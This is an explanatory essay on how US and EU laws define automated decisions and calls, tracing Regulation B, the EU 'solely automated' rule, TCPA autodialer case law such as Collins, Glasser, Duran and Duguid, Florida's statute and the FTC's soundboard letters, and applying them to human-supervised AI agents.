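# How legal definitions of automation fail when people supervise or voice AI agents

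## How statutes came to define conduct as automated, 1974–2002

An automation definition is the part of a statute that makes its duties apply only when a machine, rather than a person, has acted or decided. US and European legislators began writing these definitions in the 1970s, first for decisions about people and later for telephone marketing. The test in US telephone law is whether a caller used an "automatic telephone dialing system" or an "artificial or prerecorded voice"; in EU data protection law, whether a decision rests "solely" on automated processing; and in EU marketing law, whether a calling system works "without human intervention".

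An ordinary exception relieves a company of only one duty, but when a case falls outside a law's definition of automation, none of that law's duties apply, whether to get consent, give notice or hear an appeal. For example, if a US company uses an autodialer (automatic telephone dialing system) to make sales calls to mobile phones, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) requires the prior express consent of the person called. If it makes the same pitch with a live voice and equipment that doesn't meet the definition, that consent rule does not apply. Laws on fraud and do-not-call lists still do, but the person called loses the protection that Congress wrote with machines in mind, and may not notice any difference.

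### Five arrangements

The hard cases are those in which a person and a machine share the work. Some involve a human-supervised AI agent, meaning software that carries out a task of several steps while a person can watch, approve or stop it. Others involve much older equipment. Most of them resemble one of these five arrangements:

- (A) Click-to-call. Software at a roofing company picks the next number from a list of homeowners and shows it on a screen. A worker clicks, and the machine dials. She does this several hundred times a day and has no say in who comes next.
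- (B) Played recordings. A worker selling home alarms listens to the customer and answers by pressing buttons, each of which plays a clip that an actor recorded earlier. The trade calls this soundboard or avatar software.
- (C) Monitored AI voice. An AI voice rings people about their car insurance and holds the conversation by itself. One employee watches the transcripts of eight calls at a time and can break into any of them.
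- (D) Person reading an AI script. Software listens to a call about an unpaid bill and writes each reply as the call goes on. A debt collector reads the replies aloud in his own voice.
- (E) Person approving a software recommendation. Software marks a loan application "decline". A bank employee opens the file, sees the mark and a score, and clicks to confirm.

People could truthfully describe each of these events as something a person did or as something a machine did. In B, the person chooses the words and a recording supplies the voice, while in D, software chooses the words and the person supplies the voice. In C, the employee may do nothing all day.

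### Credit scoring and the loan officer's judgment

The earliest of the texts arose from concern about older borrowers. Its drafters, if anything, trusted formulas more than they trusted loan officers, and they were not especially afraid of machines.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Congress then set out to add race, religion, age and other grounds, but had difficulty with age. The Senate Banking Committee's report of January 1976, reproduced in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), described discrimination against the elderly as the abuse that came up most often in the hearings. But lenders told the committee that age was among the best predictors of repayment in their new scoring systems, which typically gave points for eight to twelve characteristics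 of an applicant. To show that its scores worked, one large retailer reported that about 10 percent of balances were two to eight months overdue among customers in the lowest score band, compared with about 2 percent in the highest.

Some senators on the committee objected that a score burdens each applicant with the record of similar past applicants. The majority answered that a carefully built system was "more fair and less discriminatory" than the impressions of individual loan officers. They added that a table of points would not qualify if it merely recorded what a lender's officers already believed, however numerical it looked. Most later definitions of automation lack this distinction.

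The U.S. Senate would have allowed credit scoring systems to consider both age and income from public assistance. The House and Senate negotiators, whose main concern was that scoring should not hurt the elderly, kept age and dropped public assistance. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* therefore allowed lenders to use any "empirically derived credit system" that considered age, if it was "demonstrably and statistically sound" and assigned no "negative factor or value" to an elderly applicant's age.

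It fell to the central bank to say what those words meant. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Regulation B* (1977) sorted every method of judging borrowers into two kinds. An empirically derived system gives points or weights to attributes of the applicant, and takes those weights from a comparison of the lender's own good and bad borrowers. To count as demonstrably and statistically sound, it had to meet four further conditions:

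1. The data came from all applicants or from a proper sample of them.
2. The lender built the system to predict creditworthiness for legitimate business purposes.
3. In validation, the system separated good borrowers from bad at a statistically significant rate.
4. The lender checked it again periodically and adjusted it where necessary.

A "judgmental system" was any other system for evaluating an applicant.

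In practice, the two kinds of system differed in how lenders could use age. A lender with a sound scoring system could give a 25-year-old fewer points than a 45-year-old simply because 25-year-olds in its files had repaid less often. But according to the Federal Reserve's *Annual Report to Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1977), an applicant of 62 or over had to score at least as well for age as the best-treated younger group, and the Board picked 62 because Social Security retirement benefits could begin then. A lender with a judgmental system could consider age only to assess some other fact about the particular applicant, such as whether her income would last until the loan was repaid. Regulation B gives the example of an elderly applicant who wants a 30-year mortgage with 5 percent down. The lender may refuse those terms because the loan would outlast her life expectancy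 and selling the house might not cover the debt, though she might qualify with a larger down payment and a shorter loan.

The drafters therefore focused on the decision, specifically the method used to reach it. Neither definition mentions a computer. A clerk adding up points from a validated paper scorecard was using an empirically derived system, while a computer program that nobody had validated was a judgmental one. The Federal Reserve (2010) confirmed the second point in its March testimony, which classed as judgmental any system that failed the test of validation. Still, officials seem to have had a person in mind. A 2007 Federal Reserve report said traditional judgmental systems may rely on "the subjective evaluation of loan officers".

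Many lenders combine scoring with human judgment, and Regulation B went further in addressing this than any of the texts that followed it. Its 1977 definition already covered a score that decided an application "alone or in conjunction with" other information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has since taken over the regulation, and its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.6*, lets a lender run a score and then have someone weigh other factors, such as the applicant's cash flow. The scoring part keeps its legal status, but the lender may not consider age directly in the judgmental part. For example, if a 24-year-old loses points for her age and a loan officer then reviews her file, he may not count her youth against her again.

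This rule is sensible where the two parts happen in sequence and each leaves a record. But the parts are less separate than they seem, because the total score an officer sees already includes the applicant's age. The rule fits Arrangement E even less well, because the employee there adds no factors of his own, so there is no separate judgment for the rule to govern.

Misclassifying a lender's system does limited damage. Any system that fails the definition of a sound scoring system counts as "judgmental," and the rules on age are tighter for judgmental systems, so the lender ends up with less freedom. Under either classification, the Act bans discrimination and requires the lender to act on a completed application within thirty days. The lender must also give specific reasons for a refusal (in writing or on request), whether a formula or a person made the decision. Most of the later texts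 lack comparable safeguards.

### Decisions by data file: France in 1978, the EU in 1995

French legislators were worried about the state. In 1974 *Le Monde* reported on SAFARI, a government project to link official files on individuals through a single identity number. The outcry led to the law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and freedoms, whose second article probably contains the first general rule against decisions by machine.

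The first of that article's two sentences barred any court decision involving an assessment of human conduct from having as its basis ("pour fondement") an automated processing of information that gave a profile of the person or of his personality. The second, which covered administrative and private decisions of that type, added one word and barred such processing only as the sole basis ("pour seul fondement"). A prefect or a bank manager could therefore rely partly on a computer profile, but a judge could not. It is hard to see how an outsider could tell partial reliance from complete reliance.

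The third article of the same law was broader. It let anyone learn of and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when others relied on the results against them, even if a human being had also taken part. A French borrower in arrangement E might therefore have had no complaint under the second article but a valid one under the third. Although the 1978 law contained both models, laws elsewhere later adopted the narrower one, which included the word "only".

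The EU adopted a similar rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. The article gave every person the right "not to be subject to a decision" that had legal effects for them or significantly affected them, if that decision was "based solely on automated processing of data" meant to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. Like the earlier rule, it focused on the decision. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) traces the policy behind the present version of the rule to fears that fully automated processes harm human dignity and lead human decision-makers to abdicate responsibility.

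The wording fits the second fear badly, because a person can abdicate a decision only if a person is involved in it. The European Commission's 1992 explanatory memorandum described the danger that the output of sophisticated software looks objective and incontrovertible, and that "a human decision-maker may attach undue weight" to it. The bank employee in arrangement E, who is present and clicking, fits that description. Yet the word "solely", read literally, excludes his case from the article because he is there.

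The Commission included "solely" to leave room for software as an aid. By 1995 nearly every office decision passed through a computer at some point, and a rule without that word might have caught all of them. The Commission's memorandum also suggests a reading under which the employee's click would not have exempted the bank. The Commission objected to "the strict application by the user" of the system's results, and gave the example of an employer who rejects a job-seeker based only on a computerised psychological test. Someone at that employer presumably still sends the rejection letter, so on this reading a person who adds nothing to the result does not count. Later writers call this role nominal oversight, meaning a formal place in the process that does not affect the outcome in practice. But this reading comes from the memorandum, and the article itself contained no test for telling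 a real decision-maker from a nominal one.

Other rights depended on the same phrase. The Directive allowed solely automated decisions in connection with a contract, for example, but if the decision went against the person, it required safeguards such as a chance to put his point of view. A separate article gave people a right to know the logic of automated processing, but the guaranteed minimum covered only decisions within Article 15. A lender that could point to a human decision-maker might therefore use the same argument to avoid the right to object, the right to be heard and the guaranteed explanation.

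The EU's General Data Protection Regulation kept the word "solely" in Article 22, so anyone who keeps a person in the chain can still make the argument. Between 2015 and 2020, as Palmiotto recounts, the UK Home Office used software to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers looked harder at applicants with worse ratings. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool in 2020, mainly on grounds of discrimination and secrecy, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It dropped the tool that August, before a court could hear the case, so no court tested that reply. This was a weaker form of arrangement E, since the software sorted files and recommended no outcome. An applicant with the worst rating might still reasonably have felt that something had already been decided about her.

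### Calls: who starts them and what voice speaks

In regulating telephone marketing, the drafters were mostly concerned with the number of calls, which machines had made cheap, rather than with judgment. Senator Ernest Hollings, who sponsored the TCPA, called computerised calls "the scourge of modern civilization" and said they interrupted dinner and forced the sick and elderly out of bed (Saunders, 2019, *Comments of National Consumer Law Center*). The Senate committee behind the bill gave privacy as one reason for it and also mentioned commerce and public safety. Calls threatened public safety because machines that dialled through blocks of numbers also reached hospitals and emergency services, and could tie up their lines.

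Congress dealt with this through two separate triggers. The first is the use of an automatic telephone dialing system, which the Act defines as equipment with "the capacity" to store or produce numbers to be called, "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. This definition covers the equipment itself, regardless of how anyone is using it. The second trigger is the use of "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in the call. Calls to mobile phones, emergency lines and hospital rooms require consent if either trigger applies. For ordinary home lines, only the second trigger counts, so this part of the Act did not require consent when an autodialer rang a house and put a live salesman on the line.

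In its report, the Senate committee called recorded calls a greater nuisance than calls from "live" persons. It argued that a machine could respond only in preprogrammed ways, kept the caller from feeling the irritation of the person called, filled up answering machine tapes, and sometimes held the line after the person had hung up. In 1991 all of these points distinguished recordings from people. The comparison no longer holds for Arrangement C, because an AI voice can respond to nearly anything. It also doesn't fit Arrangement B, where the customer hears only clips but a worker is listening and may well notice the irritation.

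Article 13 of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive required prior consent for direct marketing through "automated calling systems without human intervention (automatic calling machines)", fax, or electronic mail. The phrase "without human intervention" came from a 1997 EU telecommunications directive. For other marketing calls, each member state could either require consent or let people opt out.

The preamble to the 2002 Directive gives mainly economic reasons for its rules. Automated calls, faxes and e-mails are easy and cheap for the sender and burden the recipient. "Person-to-person voice telephony calls" cost the sender more, so lighter rules might be justified. For the drafters, using a human caller limited the number of calls, because she had to be paid and could talk to only one household at a time. They focused on how the call was made and took the absence of a person as a sign that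 this limit was gone.

### One actor at a time

Drafters in this period knew that a machine might do one stage and a person the next. Regulation B provided for combined systems. The TCPA plainly covers a call that a machine dials and a person then conducts. Saunders, writing as a consumer advocate, makes this point against a company that wanted human interaction to count in its favour, and the statute's text supports her.

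These laws did not provide for a person and a machine sharing a single stage. They treated a call as dialed by a machine or by a person, a voice as a recording or someone talking, and a bank's decision as based solely on automated processing or made by a human being. The one real exception is the French rule for courts, which made any reliance on a profile unlawful, regardless of who had decided. Regulation B comes close to a second, but it too splits the decision into parts and gives each part its own rule.

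Defining automation by the absence of a person was a reasonable simplification for the technology of the time. A calling machine in 1991 could not hold a conversation, and a live person on the line removed much of what made machine calls objectionable. The drafters used "no person involved" as a stand-in for harms that were harder to put into a statute, such as the volume of calls or decisions made without anyone thinking about them. The stand-in works as long as adding a person removes the harm. In arrangement A, adding a person probably does not, because a worker who clicks once per call may slow the machine by only a few seconds, and the household still gets a call from a list that software is working through.

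Whether her click takes the call outside the law depends on which step the human must intervene in: choosing the number, dialling it, or holding the conversation that follows. The ePrivacy Directive made "human intervention" the test but did not define it. The TCPA's definition of an autodialer doesn't contain the phrase, though US regulators and courts later developed a human intervention test for applying it.

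## Autodialers and the person who clicks to place the call, 2003–2026

The human intervention test began as a remark in an order that regulators hoped would bring more machines under the TCPA. By 2003 telemarketers had largely stopped dialling numbers at random, because calling from lists was more cost-effective. They loaded the lists into predictive dialers, which time calls so that a sales agent should be free whenever somebody answers. But the TCPA's definition of an autodialer requires a random or sequential number generator, and a machine working through a bought list does not obviously use one.

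The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the rules under the Act, decided that predictive dialers still met the definition of an autodialer. In its order, printed in the Federal Register (2003) that July, it reasoned that the source of the numbers had changed but the equipment's basic function, "the capacity to dial numbers without human intervention", had not. It worried that excluding predictive dialers would let a company easily evade the law by attaching the right software and a database of numbers to a dialer. The company could then call hospitals and emergency lines with equipment that would be illegal without those additions.

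The FCC was describing what the old and new machines had in common. It did not say how much a person had to do, or at which stage, before a call stopped being automatic. Companies then used the sentence to argue that if an autodialer dials without a person, a machine that cannot dial until a person acts is not an autodialer. They had good reason to argue this, since the Act lets people sue for at least $500 for each unlawful call or text.

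In 2015 the FCC declined to settle when a system counted as an autodialer. It said the answer depended on how the equipment worked and how much it relied on human intervention, which made it "a case-by-case determination" (Federal Bar Association 2018). The same order also counted anything a device could do after a change of software. In March 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down that part because it would have made every smartphone an autodialer. According to LexBlog, the judges also criticized the FCC for giving "no meaningful guidance" on whether an autodialer must dial without any human intervention. By then, trial judges had been applying the human-intervention test for years.

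### Clickers and closers

Many of the cases in front of them concerned a single product. LiveVox, a call-centre software company, sold a system called Human Call Initiator, and the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, in *Collins v. National Student Loan Program* (2018), described how a student loan agency used it:

1. The agency sorted its borrowers' numbers into mobile phones and landlines, and uploaded the mobile numbers to the system.
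2. The software picked a number and showed it to a worker called a clicker agent.
3. She clicked a box on the screen, and the software dialled.
4. If somebody answered, she transferred the call to a "closer agent", who did the talking.

This is arrangement A, except that one person starts the call and another has the conversation. For landlines, the agency used a different LiveVox product that had some predictive features and needed no clicker. The law did not require consent for autodialed calls to home lines, so the agency paid people to click only for calls where a human click could make a legal difference.

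Maurice Collins had fallen behind on his student loans. The agency called his mobile phone 206 times between 7 January and 3 October 2015, an average of more than five calls a week. He told it to stop at least once, but the calls continued until the loan defaulted and passed to the Department of Education.

One of Collins's two arguments was that the two LiveVox products were modes of a single system, which could plainly dial on its own. Judge Renée Marie Bumb rejected this because the products ran on separate servers with separate software, as Collins had admitted, and because the appeals court above her had held that only a system's present abilities count.

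He also argued that the human intervention had to be "meaningful" and that the click was not. The clicker agent had to work through the list on her screen from bottom to top, with no button to decline or skip a number. Bumb granted that the level of human intervention "may seem minimal", but the system could not start a call without the click, and every court to examine the question had found that sufficient. She cited seven earlier rulings, from New Jersey, Massachusetts, Nevada, Michigan, Illinois and Florida, and gave judgment for the agency. *LiveVox HCI Is Still Not an Autodialer So Stop Asking*, by the defence firm Sessions, counted at least nine rulings for the system and none against.

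That score is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the judges were mostly looking at one product and citing one another. They were deciding whether the machine could dial before someone clicked, and nobody disputed that it couldn't. They gave little attention to the harder question of whether a person who cannot say no is intervening in anything. In fairness, neither the statute nor the FCC's phrase included the word "meaningful." Collins would probably have lost anyway, because he had also admitted that the system had no random or sequential number generator.

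Consumer groups saw clicker systems as a way to evade the law. The Consumer Federation of America's *Comments on Interpretation of TCPA in Light of ACA International* (2018) asked the FCC to shut down these systems, in which a person clicks "over and over again" to launch calls for a set of other agents. Companies disagreed, and Hilton Grand Vacations (2021), which sells timeshares, told the Supreme Court that firms like it had accepted "more expensive, less efficient equipment" to comply with the FCC's reading of the law.

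Both accounts can be true. Paying a person to click adds to the cost of a call, and cost had helped keep the number of live calls down. But the clicker spends little time on each call, and the closer, who costs more, joins only after somebody has picked up. One man received 206 calls in nine months under this arrangement, so for him, at least, it did not limit volume much.

### Three answers in 2020

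In the first half of 2020, two appeals courts and the FCC disagreed about what a person must do for a dialing system not to count as an autodialer.

In January 2020 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, decided Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations. Hilton's system placed a call only after an employee pressed a "Make Call" button. It then "dials the numbers itself", as the court put it in a passage quoted in the law firm Manatt's *Circuit Split Continues*. The judges held that pressing the button was enough human intervention to keep the system from counting as an autodialer, even though the machine did all the dialling. Justia's *Glasser v. Hilton Grand Vacations Co., LLC* (2020) lists another reason first: neither Hilton's system nor that of a second company in the same appeal used randomly or sequentially generated numbers.

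In April 2020, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on both points in *Duran v. La Boom Disco, Inc.* Radames Duran had texted a code to a nightclub in Queens to get into a party for free. Over the next year and a half, the club sent him advertisements by text, at least 300 by his count and 121 by the club's. Courts treat a text as a call under the TCPA. An employee uploaded the list of numbers, wrote the message, chose when to send it and clicked "send", and two online programs then sent it to hundreds of recipients at once.

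The trial judge had ruled for the club because a person chose when the messages went out. She based this on the FCC's 2003 order, which called timing the principal feature of predictive dialers. The Second Circuit thought she had wrongly treated a feature of one kind of autodialer as a feature of all of them, since many early autodialers couldn't set their own timing either.

The appeals judges instead asked what it means to dial. Using a dictionary, they defined it as entering the digits of a number to make a call. Someone who clicks "send" on a bulk message is telling a machine to dial, and is "one step removed" from dialing. The judges compared the click to flipping an "on" switch. Every machine needs a person at some point, so if switching it on were enough intervention, no dialer would ever be automatic.

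In June 2020 the FCC answered a coalition of companies that provide or use "peer-to-peer" texting, in which workers send texts to people on a list one at a time. The ruling, *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification*, came from the head of the agency's consumer bureau, not from the commissioners. According to JD Supra's *FCC Issues Declaratory Ruling*, a texting platform is not an autodialer if it requires a person to "actively and affirmatively manually dial" each number and send each message separately, and if it can't send more than one message any other way. The bureau didn't say whether the coalition's own platform qualified, because it lacked the facts to decide.

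So it approved something that might not exist. A month later, the National Consumer Law Center (2020) appealed to the full commission. The center said the platforms were invented to evade consumer protections, and complained that the calling industry was already citing the ruling as an exemption for all texts and for autodialed voice calls.

| Ruling | What the person did | The decisive act | Is a worker who clicks once per call (arrangement A) using an autodialer? |
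|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, Collins (2018) | Clicked to release each call | Starting the call | No |
| Trial court, Duran (2019) | Sent one text to a whole list | Choosing the time | Probably not |
| Eleventh Circuit, Glasser (2020) | Pressed "Make Call" for each call | Starting the call | No |
| U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, Duran (2020) | Sent one text to a whole list | Entering the number, or something equivalent | Unclear |
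| FCC bureau (2020) | Hypothetical | Dialling each number and sending each message | Depends on whether a click is "manually" dialling |

Duran and Glasser, which are usually contrasted, did conflict on the number generator but may conflict less on clicking. The club's employee clicked once to send hundreds of texts, while Hilton's clicked once for each call. A judge could therefore accept both results by asking how many calls or texts each click sends.

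The reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Second Circuit had to explain why its definition of dialling did not make every phone owner who taps a friend's name an autodialer user. It answered that the name stands in for one particular number, so tapping it is a form of speed-dialling. A clicker agent's click also corresponds to one particular number, shown on her screen. But she didn't choose that number and cannot refuse it, and it seems odd to say that she dials a number that software has picked, queued and entered. The court never had to decide whether she does.

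### Facebook v. Duguid

It probably never will, because a year later the Supreme Court made the question unimportant. Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but Facebook kept texting him security alerts about logins to an account. He sued, arguing that a system that stores numbers and dials them automatically is an autodialer.

An autodialer must be able to "store or produce" numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and the case depended on whether the last phrase applies to "store" as well as "produce". If it applies only to "produce", any machine that stores a list and dials it qualifies, but if it applies to both, a machine dialling from an ordinary customer list does not.

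The Second Circuit had followed the Ninth Circuit in adopting the broader reading in Duran, for two main reasons. First, a machine that stores numbers using a generator must also have produced them that way, so the word "store" adds nothing on the narrow reading. Second, Congress had later exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government, which would be strange if autodialers could only dial at random, since debt collectors don't call random numbers. The Eleventh Circuit answered both arguments in Glasser. It accepted some redundancy between "store" and "produce," and said the debt exemption made sense for calls with recorded voices, which the same provision restricts. It also thought that attaching the generator phrase to only one verb was "more like 'surgery'" than ordinary reading.

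In April 2021 all nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Facebook. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Duran v. La Boom Disco, Inc* (2025), a short order made necessary by that ruling, summarizes the holding that equipment is an autodialer only if it can use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. Facebook sent its alerts to particular numbers linked to accounts, so its system was not an autodialer.

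Duguid had used the human intervention test to reassure the Court that his definition would not cover ordinary smartphones, because a person has to operate them. The justices replied in a footnote that all devices require some human intervention, whether someone sets a phone to answer texts automatically or orders a computer to dial numbers at random. They declined to decide "how much automation is too much".

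Duguid left the disagreement of 2020 unresolved but made it largely moot. The clicking cases were about whether a small human contribution was enough to escape the definition of an autodialer. That question matters only if the equipment would be an autodialer without the person, and most equipment now would not be, because nearly every business that calls people works from a list. The roofing company in arrangement A could dismiss the worker who clicks, let the software call every homeowner on its list unaided, and still not be using an autodialer under federal law.

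For a machine that generates random numbers, whether clicking "send" counts as dialling is still an open question in theory. The Second Circuit reasoned in Duran that it does not, but that reasoning lost its authority when the Supreme Court vacated the judgment in 2021, although no higher court had disagreed with it. When the Second Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in July 2025, it discussed only the number generator.

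The decision affected more than calls placed by a click. The National Consumer Law Center's *Best Practices Today's Fast Changing TCPA Environment* says the right to sue over automated calls now applies far less to text messages. But the decision did not end TCPA litigation. Jenner & Block's *The Ninth and Seventh Circuits Revive Robocall Suits Under the TCPA* (2021) describes two appeals courts reviving suits on the same day that August, one over job-recruitment robocalls and the other over health-insurance robocalls. The Supreme Court had left unchanged both the rule on artificial and prerecorded voices and the do-not-call rules.

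### Florida changes one word

States can write their own definitions, and Florida's took effect three months after Duguid. Its 2021 law required a company to get written consent before making a sales call that involved "an automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers" or a recorded message. It also let people sue for $500 a call. The law did not mention random or sequential numbers, and its coverage depended on the system involved in the call rather than on the equipment's capacity.

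Because of the word "or", automating either the choice of a number or the dialling was enough to trigger the requirement for written consent. In arrangement A the software chooses the next homeowner, so the roofing company would have needed written consent even if the worker had typed all ten digits by hand. A company could no longer avoid the requirement by having a person do one step and a machine do the other.

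After businesses complained of many lawsuits, the legislature changed "selection or dialing" to "selection and dialing" in May 2023. It also limited the rule to unsolicited calls. Before suing over unwanted texts, people now had to reply "STOP" and wait fifteen days. The changes also applied to pending class actions if a court had not yet certified the class.

With "and" in place, a company can avoid the law by having a person do just one of the two steps. If the roofing company's worker types the number, the law does not cover the call, even though software chose whom to call. If she clicks, the answer depends on whether she or the machine dials, which was also the question in 2020. Under the reasoning in Duran, the machine dials and the household keeps its protection. Under the reasoning in Collins, a company would argue that its system is not automated because it cannot dial until she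 acts. The Florida statute does not define an automated system, and the Supreme Court's footnote does not help interpret a state law with different wording.

A company might also dispute the other half of the phrase by arguing that an employee "selected" the numbers when she uploaded the list. The 2021 wording made most of these arguments pointless.

### Wofford and the Mojo dialer

Gail Wofford received hundreds of calls from a debt collector, Portfolio Recovery Associates, and sued it without a lawyer. The collector used a LiveVox product called PRA Manual Click. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave judgment against her before trial (*Wofford v. Portfolio Recovery Associates*).

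The collector relied mainly on a statement from a LiveVox executive, who said the product could not generate random or sequential numbers or dial predictively, did not store numbers, and required a person to launch every call. Wofford had printouts of web pages about LiveVox's other products. She also argued that a car able to go 120 miles an hour is still that car when driven slowly. The judge replied that LiveVox had fitted this customer's car with a governor that held it to 60. Under Duguid, the lack of a number generator would have been enough to defeat her autodialer claim. The judge listed the manual launch among the product's features but did not consider how much the person launching the calls actually did.

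Wofford also said she remembered prerecorded messages, but a child had erased her answering machine, and the judge would not send the claim to trial on her memory alone. LiveVox's other products could play recordings, but that did not help her, because the voice rule, unlike the autodialer rule, depends on what the caller actually used.

The ruling is a weak precedent. In *NICE WIN!*, the defence lawyer Eric Troutman told readers to take it for what it was worth, since Wofford had no lawyer and no expert to examine the system, and courts in that region define an autodialer very narrowly. The ruling does show a practical problem with a definition that depends on equipment. A plaintiff can testify that her phone rang hundreds of times, but the facts that decide her case are on a server owned by the defendant's supplier.

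In Howard, another 2026 case, Republicans had sent unsolicited video messages to potential voters. Troutman (2026) reports in *ODDBALL* that the Ninth Circuit found no violation because the voter had to click on a thumbnail to play the video. A person's click again took a message outside the Act, but this time the person was the recipient, whom the Act protects.

In New Jersey, Richard Zelma, also without a lawyer, sued Aaron Ram, a real estate agent who had called his home to ask if he wanted to sell it. Zelma said that Ram had used Mojo, a "power dialing" platform. Ram cited Collins to argue that his platform, like the clicker system, was not an autodialer. The judge said in May 2026 that Ram was raising facts too early in the case and that the point was "immaterial" to the claim anyway, according to the National Law Review's *NO ROBOTS, NO MERCY* (2026). Zelma had sued over calls to a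 residential line, where the autodialer rule does not apply.

The National Law Review expects the ruling to encourage more suits about voices. It may, but the distinction the judge applied had been in the statute since 1991, and the Eleventh Circuit had said much the same in Glasser. In that case, the court found that one defendant's use of an artificial or prerecorded voice was an "independent basis" for liability (Ad Law Access, *The Eleventh Circuit Weighs In On ATDS Definition*, 2020).

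Ram still lost most of his motion to dismiss, according to TCPAWorld's *MAX TCPA CLARITY* (2026), because Zelma had also sued under the do-not-call rules, which apply however a call is dialled. Zelma's prerecorded-voice claim failed because the only voice in his complaint besides his own was Ram's, speaking live. If Ram had pressed a button to play a recording of himself, that claim would have depended on what counts as a prerecorded voice, regardless of who dialled.

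## Recorded voices played by human operators, 2009–2026

Call centres have used soundboard (or avatar) software, the kind in arrangement B, to make sales calls for about two decades. In 2009 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, concluded that these calls were not robocalls, the everyday name for marketing calls that play a recording. FTC staff reversed that conclusion in 2016.

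Manatt's *Oklahoma Federal Court Sides With Plaintiff’s Vicarious Liability TCPA Claim* describes how Yodel Technologies ran its calls. A predictive dialer rang the numbers and, when it detected that a potential customer had answered, passed the call to an agent trained to play recordings. The agent listened and clicked on a clip, which might be a greeting, a question about the house or an answer to a common objection. Soundboard systems generally also let the agent break in with her own voice when no clip fits. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Soundboard Association v. U.S. Federal Trade Commission* (2017), the customer only sometimes learns that there is a person on the line.

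More importantly, as it turned out, the software lets an agent conduct several calls at the same time, because no single call ties up her voice.

This makes soundboard the closest precedent for a human-supervised AI agent that talks on the telephone. In both cases the customer hears a machine while a person follows the conversation, possibly along with several others, and can interrupt it. The main difference is that the soundboard operator picks every sentence, whereas in arrangement C the software picks its own and the employee watches eight transcripts. The operator therefore has much more control than the employee, so if the operator's part in the call makes no legal difference, the employee's is unlikely to make one.

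### Two letters from the same official

In 2008 the FTC amended its Telemarketing Sales Rule, which is separate from the TCPA, to require a person's written agreement before a company makes a sales call "that delivers a prerecorded message". The FTC explained that a ringing telephone is disruptive anyway, but that the intrusion may be immeasurably worse "when there is no human being on the other end of the line". Soundboard calls fit the rule's wording because they play prerecorded messages, but the FTC's reason for the rule doesn't apply to them because a human operator is on the line.

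Call Assistant, a telemarketer, asked Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff whether new restrictions on robocalls applied to calls in which human agents played recordings. It told the staff that its agents heard every word the customer spoke, decided what to answer, and could interrupt any recording at any time. In September 2009 Lois Greisman, an associate director at the agency, replied that the restrictions did not prohibit such calls. An ordinary robocall, she wrote, lacks "a live agent who controls the content and continuity of what is said". She added that her opinion held only if companies worked as Call Assistant had described, and that it did not bind the FTC's commissioners. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, recounted this exchange in *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018).

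Over the following years, the FTC received complaints that did not fit the description. People said that the recorded answers had nothing to do with their questions, that no live person came on the line when they asked for one, or that the call ended when they asked a question. FTC staff also gathered evidence that agents routinely held separate conversations with several customers at once. Companies doing this cited the 2009 letter as a defence when consumers sued them.

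At a meeting with FTC staff in February 2016, representatives of a telemarketing trade group acknowledged that one agent frequently handled several calls at once. One representative said that no call centre would use soundboard if the FTC limited agents to one call at a time, because the equipment paid for itself only by increasing the number of calls each agent could handle.

That remark is relevant to AI agents. Soundboard was profitable because it let one agent handle several calls at once, although Call Assistant had presented it as a substitute for the agent's voice. Lawmakers had been willing to regulate live calls less strictly partly because each one occupied a paid employee. Soundboard weakened that limit on the number of calls, even though it still required a paid employee.

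Greisman also signed the second letter, in November 2016. It withdrew the first, effective May 2017, for both factual and textual reasons. Staff had assumed in 2009 that soundboard stood in for the agent's own voice, but nobody can hold several conversations at once in her own voice. A soundboard call also plays recordings to the customer, so it does "deliver a prerecorded message", in the rule's words.

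The two reasons lead to different rules. A company could comply by giving each call its own agent if the problem was agents handling several calls at once, but not if it was the recording. According to the National Law Review, the letter described calls as "virtually indistinguishable from normal two-way conversations" when one agent stays throughout and listens to every word. But staff also said that limiting agents to one call at a time would not change their analysis, JD Supra reported in 2017. So although agents handling several calls led staff to reconsider the issue, their decision rested on the use of recordings.

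The letter applied only to outbound sales calls. A company could still use soundboard to answer calls from customers or to make calls that did not involve sales.

### The Soundboard Association goes to court

The Soundboard Association, a trade group of companies that make or use the software, sued the FTC in January 2017. It argued that the FTC had in effect made a new rule without first inviting public comment, and that the rule unconstitutionally restricted speech. Charities may play recordings to existing donors without written consent, but not to people who have never given, and the association said this exception treated speech differently according to its content. It did not ask the judges to rule that a clip chosen by a live agent is something other than a prerecorded message.

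The District Court rejected both arguments in April 2017. It held that the letter was the FTC's settled position, and so open to challenge, but that the letter only interpreted an existing rule and so needed no public comment. It also found that the exception for charities did not depend on what callers said, and that the whole restriction was a permissible limit on the time, place and manner of speech.

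A year later the D.C. Circuit threw out that judgment and dismissed the suit in a 2–1 decision. The majority held that the staff letter was not final agency action because the commissioners could disagree with it at any time and the association could still ask them for their own opinion. Judge Patricia Millett, dissenting, asked why one should "let reality get in the way of a good bureaucratic construct". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2019, according to MS Law Group's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Case Challenging FTC Classification of Soundboard Technology*.

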